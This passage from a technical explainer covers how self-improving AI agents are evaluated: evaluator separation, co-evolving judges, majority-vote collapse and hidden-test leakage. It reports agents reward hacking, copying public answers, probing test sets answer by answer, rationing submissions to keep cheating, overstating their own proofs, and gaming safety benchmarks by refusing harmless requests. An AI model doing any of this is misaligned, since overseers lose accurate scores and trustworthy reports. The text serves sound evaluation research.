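The evaluator also needs the power to undo the changes it rejects, because even an evaluator that correctly detects bad changes can have little effect if the loop keeps them. In an early version of Park and Choi's experiment, rejected changes stayed on the website, and the final number of sign-ups did not clearly differ between evaluators. The differences appeared only when a rejection restored the previous version.

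A generator can also gain power by helping to set the standard for its own work. In the first version of Anthropic's application-building harness, the generator proposed what it would build at each stage and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. For one stage, this produced 27 specific criteria, which made the evaluator's findings easier to act on. But a generator could propose checks that it can easily pass, so this arrangement depends on the evaluator noticing what the proposal leaves out.

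Protecting an evaluator from interference doesn't correct its mistakes, and a generator can still learn to exploit them. For example, the models that learned to answer math problems with "{" didn't need access to their judge's code.

### Is separation always necessary?

The generator and evaluator don't need separate roles, contexts or models when a sound program can check the work completely, because any bias the generator has toward its own work doesn't affect the check. OpenAI's models found the Navier–Stokes proof and also translated it into Lean, but the Lean check doesn't depend on the models' assessment of the proof.

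Without such a program, a separate role and a fresh context are reasonable defaults for reviewing work near the limit of the agent's ability. One more model call containing only the request and the finished work can provide both. The evidence for always using a different model is weaker. A capable reviewer from the same model family may be more useful than a weak one from another family, but a different model is worth adding when shared mistakes would have serious consequences or when the judge has to compare the agent's work with other people's.

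The evaluator needs separate information when success depends on something outside the work. For example, a sign-up page can look excellent and still lose visitors, and a stricter prompt or a stronger judge can't supply the visitor data that would show this. If the requirements are visible in the work, a judge that reads it carefully may be enough.

Separation of power comes closest to a general requirement. If an agent can alter its own score, a high score doesn't show whether the agent improved or changed the measurement, even if it chose to leave the measurement alone. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical exception because it relies on proofs instead of scores. A practical agent's score is credible only if something outside the agent's control protects it.

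## Can the evaluator be trained or evolved together with the agent?

An evaluator can improve along with the agent it grades, but the systems that achieve this use evidence that neither the agent nor the evaluator produced. Without it, the agent can come to produce incorrect work that the evaluator accepts.

### Why a fixed evaluator can run out

*Who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches stalled when the evaluator was kept fixed, which is why its system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves its evaluators. Once the agents were strong, a fixed evaluator rated all the candidates about equally, so the scores no longer showed which changes to keep. In one run, an agent wrote scientific papers for an AI reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, so the agent's score could not rise any further, even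 though the reviewer agreed with human accept-or-reject decisions only about 78% of the time.

Some fixed evaluators don't saturate like this. A program's running time, for example, can keep falling for a long time. With a fixed judge, the agent can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. And some tasks have no benchmark at all. Conference decisions can show whether an AI reviewer judges existing papers well, but there is no answer key for a paper that an agent has just written.

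If changing the evaluator can shift its standards, a higher score may mean that the agent improved or that the evaluator became more lenient.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

The simplest way to let the evaluator improve is to use the same model as generator and evaluator. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early example by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, a model judges its own answers, and its judgments serve as its training reward. Iacob and colleagues class it with methods that adapt the generator and the reward together within a single model. Each update changes both, so training may improve the model's judging as well as its answers, but a mistaken judgment can also feed back into the next round of training.

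A related method uses a majority vote instead of a verdict. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each math problem 32 times. The most common answer became the label, and each response earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. The updated model then produced the labels for the next batch.

At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. With each of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on three held-out competition sets was roughly double the original model's. But on DAPO, a difficult set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving it slowly. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote what looked like random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every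 problem.

Two other papers report the same pattern. *Co-rewarding* (2025) shows a model that reasoned correctly through a problem and then answered "0", which was wrong but matched its other responses. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting stayed stable under long training for only one of the models tested, a small one specialized in math.

### How agreement can rise without correctness

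Suppose a model answers a problem 32 times, and 20 responses give 7 while the other 12 give the correct answer, 9. Only the 20 wrong responses earn the reward, so the update makes 7 more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that for a single problem this continues until the most likely answer has a probability of 1, whether or not it is right.

The average reward is the share of responses that give the most common answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all the responses agree, whether or not they are correct, so a model that answers "0" to every problem gets the maximum reward. Always answering "0" may also be easier to learn than mathematics, which would explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw the collapse sooner on harder problems.

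It's less obvious why the method helps at all, since a vote on one problem can only return an answer that the model already prefers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the early gains by looking at a whole batch of problems, because each training step applies the sum of their adjustments to one set of weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

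The effect of the errors therefore depends on how they add up. If the correct labels push the weights in a shared direction, their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of problems, B, while errors that point in unrelated directions grow only as √B. The relative size of the errors then shrinks as 1/√B. With 256 problems, errors as large as the correct labels' effect on each problem would be about a sixteenth as large in the sum.

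Random mistakes in the reward show this most clearly. If each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, is flipped with probability ε, its expected value becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

Training compares each response with the average for its group, so the constant term ε cancels. The expected update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.4 when 30% of the rewards are wrong (ε = 0.3).

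Wilson and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine between updates, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Flipping about 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine with the true update at 1, within error. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length cut the cosine to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the true one. Majority voting's mistakes behaved like the random flips because they were specific to particular problems.

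Answering "0" to everything is the opposite case, because the error repeats on every problem and so doesn't cancel. This fits the collapse, though Wilson and colleagues' own training runs were too short to include one. Even in 20 steps, training with true answers helped more than training with voting. The model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 test problems before training, 77.2% after training with voting, and 84.5% after training with true answers.

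Shafayat and colleagues found two ways to avoid the collapse. One was to set aside 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) with their true answers and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. The other was to take all the labels from the original model before training. These fixed labels performed about as well as updated ones and were much more stable, because a model that answers "0" can no longer turn "0" into the label. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model delivered far less of the true update than fresh ones, despite being nearly as accurate.

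### DeepSeekMath-V2

Majority voting counts short final answers, so it can't grade a written proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternated between training a verifier to grade proofs and training a generator to write them. They used outside evidence at several points.

The process began with 17,503 competition problems. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was

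1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors it listed. To prevent this, the mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those scores. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. Because the verifier was trained to raise that rating, the increase is weaker evidence of better analyses than new expert grading would be.

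The generator had a loophole of its own. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is high only if the generator predicts the verifier's score and gives sound reasons. A correct proof that the generator recognizes as correct earns 1. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the generator admits that the proof fails, and nothing if the generator claims success.

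As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new labeled examples. At first, mathematicians labeled the proofs with help from the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds, an automated process replaced the mathematicians. It ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof was labeled correct. These labels reportedly agreed well with expert judgments.

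Running the verifier many times, like averaging a judge's scores, reduces its random errors but not its consistent ones. If the verifier never recognizes a certain kind of flaw, every run will pass a proof that contains it, and the next verifier, trained on the resulting label, will learn to accept that flaw too. Correcting this requires labels from another source.

The final evidence also came from outside the system, from mathematicians who graded the best proofs from a large search. They found that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Some of the paper's other comparisons deserve less weight because they use the system's own verifier as the grader, and the generator was trained to satisfy that verifier. The paper also doesn't compare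 the system with one that kept its first verifier throughout, so it's unclear how much the alternation contributed.

Each round's generator started from the verifier's weights, and the final search used one model to both generate and verify, so the two were never separate models in the usual sense. The important separation was between the model and the experts who scored its work.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a judge

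The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves code and prompts but does not change the model's weights. The Red Queen is a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used her as an image of species that evolve against each other.

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of agents. Each entry contains agents that do the work, judges that grade it, and a meta-agent that edits the code of all of them. The search goes through these steps:

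1. The system freezes one judge. Until the next checkpoint, this judge grades every agent's work. The interval is called an epoch.
2. The meta-agents produce new agents and also new judges, which become challengers.
3. At the checkpoint, the system scores the frozen judge and its challengers on an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with trusted labels. For paper reviewing, these are human-written papers with known accept-or-reject decisions.
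4. A challenger takes over only if its anchor score is higher. In a tie, the old judge stays.
5. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge. It grades old agents again when the search returns to them.

The anchor score is a deliberately cautious estimate of a judge's accuracy. For a judge with S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. A judge that gets 8 of 10 items right scores 0.53, while one that gets 75 of 100 right scores 0.67. The second judge scores higher despite its lower raw accuracy because it was tested on more items.

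These scores are estimates, so the system can still promote a worse judge by mistake. Iacob and colleagues limit the damage with a bound. Let Q be a judge's exact score on the whole anchor set, and suppose that every estimate is within η of the exact score. Then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

A replacement can lower the exact anchor score by at most twice the estimation error η. This is because the new judge's exact score is at most η below its estimate, its estimate is at least as high as the old judge's, and the old judge's estimate is at most η below its exact score. If η is 3 percentage points and the old judge scores 80%, the new one scores at least 74%. When the system grades every candidate on the full anchor set, η is zero and each replacement improves the exact score on that set. The bound covers one replacement at a time, so small losses could add up over several, and it applies only to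 the items in the anchor set.

Erasing the old scores was essential. In a control run that kept them, the old judge's scores continued to guide the search after a new judge replaced it, and the ranking of agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new order. Erasing scores requires more grading, so the system doubles the interval between checkpoints as the search proceeds. This limits the total regrading to 2B for a search of B evaluations, whereas regrading everything after each evaluation would take on the order of B².

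### Did the evolving judges help?

The best coding agent from the Red Queen Gödel Machine passed 82.1% of held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Both searches used the benchmark's tests, but the Red Queen Gödel Machine also used an evolving code reviewer. The held-out set had only 28 tasks, so the difference is two tasks and could easily be due to chance. On Polyglot, with 166 held-out tasks, the scores were closer, at 71.7% and 69.9%, though the Red Queen Gödel Machine used fewer tokens.

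The reviewer's verdicts may have contributed little to the DeepSWE result. The system replaced its reviewer three times before it produced the winning coder, but the reviewers in that period accepted nearly every patch, including more than 80% of those that failed the tests. Only the last reviewer distinguished good patches from bad ones, and it accepted only 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones. Evolving a reviewer could have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes in that run either affected code that the coder and reviewer shared or changed both of them.

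The largest gain was in paper writing. Each writing agent produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers accepted or rejected them.

| Reviewer | Papers from the fixed-judge search | Papers from the evolving search |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based reviewer from Sakana AI | 1% | 5% |
| Published reviewer from an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-judge search | 64% | 86% |
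| Reviewer from the evolving search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The search that found the 40.5% writer used about five times as many tokens. With roughly equal compute, the evolving search still reached 38.8%, so the extra compute explains little of the gain. The system's own reviewer also explains little of it, since the averages without that reviewer are 25.7% and 43.7%.

The panel therefore shows that the new writer's papers appeal to several judges, including some that the search didn't evolve. The 40.5% acceptance rate may not carry over to a conference, since the same papers did well or badly depending on the reviewer. No person assessed the papers, and all four reviewers could share a bias toward certain kinds of machine writing. The most lenient reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones.

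Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this leniency during the search. After each replacement, they collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

½ (good human papers accepted) + ¼ (weak human papers rejected) + ¼ (collected AI papers rejected)

where each term is a share between 0 and 1. Rejecting everything earns 0.5, the same as accepting everything. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, about 30%, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

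This treats every collected AI paper as deserving rejection, although nobody checked whether it did. A reviewer can earn the extra credit by recognizing machine-written prose, regardless of the quality of the science.

In proof writing, which system scores highest depends on the graders used. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, ahead of a hand-built system at 4.07 and the fixed-judge search at 3.73. Excluding scores from the grader that had evolved alongside it, the prover averaged 4.03, slightly below the hand-built system's 4.08 but still above the fixed-judge search's 3.60. The hand-built system also produced a greater number of fully correct proofs.

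An evolving evaluator can also be a program. In another experiment, agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the system put larger obstacles in the robot's path on a set schedule. The system then tested the agents on a different task, making the robot jump. All five searches with the obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five without them, and the average score was 19% higher. Five searches per method is a small sample, but the final score came from a physics simulation rather than an LLM judge.

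### Building a metric from small detectors

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves a metric rather than a whole judge. The metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of drawback in the agent's output, and a person can inspect the combination to see which drawback lowered a score. The system, Double Ratchet, improves this metric while a second loop creates, revises and retires the agent's skills.

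The search favors metrics that agree with a reference set of ten labeled items. It also uses agreement among metrics on unlabeled outputs. The result is then checked against a separate labeled set that the search never uses.

The unread set is needed because a search over many metrics can find a poor one that matches the reference labels by luck. Suppose a poor metric gives the right yes-or-no verdict 70% of the time. It would match all ten labels with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the search tries 100 such metrics and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one matches all ten is about 94%. A perfect score on the reference set by itself is therefore almost no evidence that a metric is good, but a lucky metric would probably fail on the unread items.

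Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on code generation, database queries and report writing. With the evolved metric, the agent achieved 88% to 110% of the held-out gain it made when the same skill loop used true answers or, where none existed, the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on labeled items, the metric collapsed into a detector that no longer measured anything useful.

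Even with the labeled items, the agent's report-writing skills came to exploit the rubric, which an independent judge detected. The researchers added one detector to fix this, and another judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the comparisons that had a winner. That result again depends on a model's judgment, but the case shows the value of an evaluator that the loop doesn't optimize for.

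### Where an anchor set stops being informative

All these systems constrain the evaluator with labels from outside the loop, which they use either to train it or to decide whether a new evaluator may replace it. The benefit lasts only as long as better evaluators score higher against those labels than worse ones.

An anchor set can saturate like any other benchmark. If two judges get 97 and 98 of 100 items right, the difference is little evidence of which is better. The set can also differ too much from the work the judge has to grade. The lenient paper reviewer had the highest accuracy of the reviewers tested on human-written papers, 88%, but was too generous to AI-written ones. The anchor set contained no AI-written papers, so it couldn't reveal this.

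The labels are another limit. Conference decisions are sometimes wrong, and a judge that spots a flaw the human reviewers missed loses a point for it. Near the top of the scale, the anchor set can therefore favor a judge that repeats human mistakes over one that corrects them. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor set keeps judges accurate but also limits them to the distinctions already in the set.

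They suggest using the anchor set as a guardrail, so that a new judge must roughly maintain its accuracy there while improving on some other measure. *DecoEvo* (2026) applies a similar rule to a model that writes rubrics. It accepts a new version of the model only if that version does better on at least one kind of audit, such as a check for what a rubric omits, without becoming much worse on another. But its auditors are frozen, so the rubrics can improve only in ways those auditors can detect.

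A more direct remedy is to have people label samples of the agent's latest work, as the mathematicians did in the early rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2. Labeling costs more as the work gets harder to judge. It also changes the anchor set, so the current judge and all its challengers must be rescored on the new items before their scores can be compared.

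## How do hidden tests show whether a gain is real?

Hidden tests check whether a gain also appears on tasks that played no part in producing or choosing the improved version. If it does, the gain is more likely to be real. Hidden tests become less useful when the self-improvement loop uses their results to make decisions, and they can't reveal a flaw they share with the visible tests.

### Three sets of tasks

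A sound evaluation divides its tasks into three sets:

- The training set is what the agent learns from. The agent can use these tasks and their results while it works.
- The selection set determines which versions the loop keeps. Researchers often call it a validation set.
- The final test set measures the chosen version once, at the end, and influences nothing before that.

A selection set is not a final test, even if it is hidden from the agent. If a loop scores 200 versions on private tasks and keeps the best, the choice of winner depends on those tasks, although no version had access to them.

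The winner's score is therefore partly luck. Suppose each of the 200 versions has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 independent tests. Their scores will spread around 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 200 values from a bell curve is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will score about 64%. On fresh tests it will fall back to 50%, because it was never better than the others.

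Larger selection sets reduce this inflation. With 10,000 tests, the best of the 200 versions would score only about 51.4%. If some versions really are better, selection tends to find one of them, but the winner's score usually still overstates its ability. The final test set measures how much of the gain remains.

### How repeated scores leak a hidden set

In that example, all 200 versions existed before anyone scored them. A self-improving agent instead uses earlier scores to design its next version. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it can inflate scores much more.

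Suppose a hidden set has 100 yes-or-no questions, and an agent submits 100 sets of random answers and sees the score for each set. The best set will score about 63%. The agent can do better by combining the sets. It first reverses all the answers in each set that scored below 50%, so that nearly every set is slightly better than chance, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will be right on about 79% of the hidden questions, but the agent would still be right only half the time on new questions.

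Less detailed feedback limits this kind of leak. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If all the feedback so far amounts to b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible sequences of feedback, so a search that follows fixed rules can have reached at most 2ᵇ different versions. With fewer possible versions, it is less likely that one of them fits the hidden set by luck.

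Thresholdout, a reusable holdout method, compares a result on the training set with the same result on the hidden set. If the two are close, it confirms only that they agree. If they differ too much, it returns a score with random noise added, so that the answer depends very little on any single hidden item. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, n, as long as it detects overfitting no more than about n² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this cap on detections as the method's main limit.

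Another remedy is the Ladder, a scoring method that Blum and Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). It reports a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a competitor can receive at most about 50 improved scores, however many entries they submit.

The table shows how the worst-case error grows with the number of versions, k, and the number of hidden tests, n. The example leaves out constant factors, so it is useful only for comparing the methods.

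| Use of the hidden set | Error grows as | Example with n = 10,000 and k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All versions chosen before any scoring | √(log k / n) | 3 points |
| Full score after every submission | √(k / n) | 32 points |
| The Ladder | (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) | 12 points |

The Ladder's guarantee helps only after many submissions, about 125 versions in this example. Before that, the ordinary leaderboard has the smaller error. When Blum and Hardt reanalyzed submissions from a real competition, they found very little overfitting to the ordinary leaderboard. The worst case assumes a competitor who exploits the scores systematically, which an automated agent may be more likely to do than a person.

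Agents that work in parallel can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a competitor has M accounts, the Ladder needs roughly M times as many hidden items to keep the same accuracy. Ten agents that each receive their own best score and share what they learn are like ten accounts. Giving the whole team a single best score avoids this.

Developers can also limit the number of submissions or regularly replace the hidden items. Replacing them is the most reliable remedy because earlier feedback cannot have revealed anything about the new items, but someone has to keep writing them.

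### Visible scores that rise alone

An agent doesn't need leaked scores to inflate its test results if it already has the answers. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents public evaluation questions with the answers in the same workspace. A simulated user kept reporting the public score and asking for a higher one. In a pilot with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the public score reached 100% in all ten runs, while accuracy on hidden examples averaged about 81%.

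The main experiment covered 34 machine-learning tasks and 13 agents, with up to 30 rounds per run. Agents exploited the public answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, including at least one run on every task. They usually copied the answers into their predictions or trained on them. Agents that performed better on hidden data tended to exploit the answers more in the first five rounds (rank correlation 0.77).

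Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BaitBench*, planted subtler shortcuts in the data. In one of their three tasks, several measurements come from the same source, such as one device. The value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x is a list of 50 measured features, β is a fixed set of weights, and b is an offset specific to the device. The public test contains the same devices as the training data, so an agent can look up each device's past values and learn its offset. The hidden test contains only new devices, whose offsets nobody can know. An agent that learned the general relationship, βᵀx, does about equally well on both tests, while one that relied on the lookup does much worse on the hidden test.

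Across seven agents, LLM judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2% with an ordinary prompt and 54.0% with one that warned against it. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

On the two tasks that measured prediction error, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 for runs the judges called hacking and 0.012 for the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. About 72% of the other runs also did slightly worse on the hidden data, so a small gap alone is not evidence of hacking.

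The 57.1% figure depends partly on what counts as a shortcut. Looking up a device's past values is sensible if the same devices will appear again, and the ordinary prompt didn't rule it out. The 54.0% figure is stronger evidence because agents in those runs had received an explicit warning.

A warning worked much better in a smaller test in *Chasing the Public Score*, where explicit wording against exploitation reduced the exploitation rate from 100% to 8.3%. Copying answers from a file may be easier to recognize as forbidden than using a pattern in the data. But agents in BaitBench often named the shortcut they were taking, so failure to notice it can't be the whole explanation. A hidden test can reveal the false gain from either kind of shortcut without relying on the agent to follow the instruction.

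### Anthropic's automated researchers

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested whether methods discovered by AI agents work beyond the data used to find them. The April study, described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

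Here W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

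The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was really a validation set. Some agents trained the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next one. Others changed the answer to one test question at a time and inferred the correct answer from the change in score. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was as tight as about 10 over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions to keep using the same tricks.

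According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on a new math dataset and 0.47 on a new code dataset, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tried only a simple way of getting the model's preferences, so the method might work better with a different setup.

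In the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, such as deception and giving in to harmful requests. For each behavior, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

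(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The loop combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method that helped on two benchmarks but did nothing on a third scored zero.

For all ten behaviors, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as a final test of the method they chose. They used Petri for the final test, a tool in which one model invents difficult conversations and a judge scores the responses. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every behavior and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

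### Why the August methods transferred better

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered most. When a team optimized against only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three more teams each optimized against a single benchmark of harmful requests, and the average change from their best methods on unseen benchmarks was close to zero. After the April study, Anthropic had recommended that agents test their ideas on several domains and datasets during the search.

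The August study also gave its agents fewer ways to exploit the scorer. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't change one answer at a time. A monitoring model checked each method's code before training, and the operating system blocked access to the held-out data. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent scored the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

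The two studies used different tasks and agent models, so their results alone can't show which change mattered. The single-benchmark runs are better evidence for using several benchmarks because they used the August setup.

Even with these precautions, a higher selection score didn't always mean a better result. On deception, where lower Petri scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the methods in similar positions scored 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited only four methods for each behavior, which is too few to tell whether gains level off above the middle of the leaderboard.

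In a further test on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and achieved 65% of the possible improvement, compared with 72% for the released version. This is weaker evidence of transfer than the earlier results because the agent optimized the Petri score directly, and the 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, with Petri as the selection set.

### AIDE²

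Srikanth and colleagues applied all three kinds of data to a self-improving research agent in their AIDE² system. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task. It then submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. The average private grade determines whether a rewrite of the agent's code replaces the current version.

Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that people had developed over two years. The inner agent never saw the private data, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the public score. But the system chose its winners by the private grades, and the agent that proposed the rewrites could read those grades, so they may still be inflated.

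The final test used four outside benchmarks covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The last version, number 85, matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. This is good evidence that the system found real improvements, especially since the selection tasks included nothing like weather forecasting.

Version 47 had a lower private grade than the last version but did better on the machine-learning competitions and the weather task. Some of the later gains may therefore have been specific to the selection tasks, or due to chance.

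On 38 combinations of graphics code and training program that the loop had never used, the rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 32% for version 85 and 39% for the human-built agent. The drop from the original agent is fairly large, but version 85 had only three fewer cases of reward hacking than the human-built agent.

### Sample size and variation between runs

A second run of the same self-improving agent can produce a different result because early chance events affect what it learns next. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that let a web-browsing agent write notes after each task and use them later, with three runs of each method. The standard deviation between runs was higher with the notes than without them in 17 of 24 comparisons, and the best and worst runs differed by up to about 10 percentage points.

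The ReasoningBank method raised the average score on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). On shuffled tasks, it lowered the score by 4.5 points. The original order began with easier tasks, which apparently helped the agent write useful notes. A published gain can therefore depend on a task order that real users won't follow.

Results from other loops also vary between runs. In Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents train language models to do well on a chosen benchmark. GPT-5.2's average score on a function-calling benchmark was 52.5, with a standard deviation of 40.8 across three runs. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports that models trained by Claude Code improved from 65.0 to 70.5 on unseen code benchmarks but fell from 65.3 to 58.7 on unseen math benchmarks. The standard deviation for math was 5.6 across three runs,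 so the fall could be partly due to chance.

More tests and more runs reduce different kinds of error. If separate runs vary with a standard deviation of σ_run, and results on individual tests vary with a standard deviation of σ_test, the error in the average is roughly

√(σ_run² / m + σ_test² / n)

for m runs that all use the same n tests. Suppose runs vary by 4 points and the agent passes about half the tests. One run on 1,000 tests has an error of about 4.3 points. Increasing this to 100,000 tests reduces the error only to 4.0, while ten runs on the original 1,000 tests reduce it to 2.0.

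*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting every run and giving no credit for a difference smaller than the spread between runs. It warns that the best run alone shows the luckiest result. The best run can still be useful when the aim is a discovery that can be tested again. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent found an important new way to formulate one problem in only two of four runs. The discovery is still valuable even though the other runs missed it, but it is weaker evidence of what the next run will achieve.

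Repeated runs are expensive, but too few can leave important questions unanswered. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an agent improved by AIDE² was also better at improving other agents. They ran it and the human-built agent three times each, and the average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. With so few runs, they could not say which was better. They also warn that if noise leads the system to accept a bad rewrite, every later version builds on it.

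Small samples can hide harm as well as exaggerate gains. The August study rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. One of its checks tested instruction-following with 200 prompts, and could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten scored lower than the original models. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 times. Some of the ten started from the same model, so they weren't fully independent, but the pattern still suggests a real loss that the individual checks missed.

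### Flaws that hidden tests share

A hidden test can't expose a false gain if the trick that produced it also works on the hidden test. In the April study, agents noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so they could label answers without using the weak model. This also worked on the separate test set of harder competition problems. The researchers caught the trick by examining what the agents had done and disqualified the results.

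By contrast, the lookup table that *SpecBench* found in place of a compiler failed every hidden test because those tests used different programs. Hidden tests are good at detecting solutions tied to particular visible items, but much worse at detecting a general strategy that satisfies the scorer for the wrong reason.

Refusing almost everything is such a strategy, because it lets a model do well on any benchmark of harmful requests, visible or hidden. In one of the August study's larger experiments, the highest-scoring method scored 48.0, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method without this problem scored 21.6. The researchers found the difference by also measuring how the model responded to harmless requests. More hidden conversations about harmful requests would not have revealed it.

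If an agent can look up the answers to the hidden tests, as agents did with the known fixes for SWE-bench Pro, its scores on the visible and hidden tests will rise together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator meant to measure, even if the agent broke no stated rule.

Finding a shared flaw therefore takes a different kind of evidence, such as the agent's logs, a measure of possible side effects, or test cases that no legitimate solution could pass.

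## How is a judge calibrated against independent evidence?

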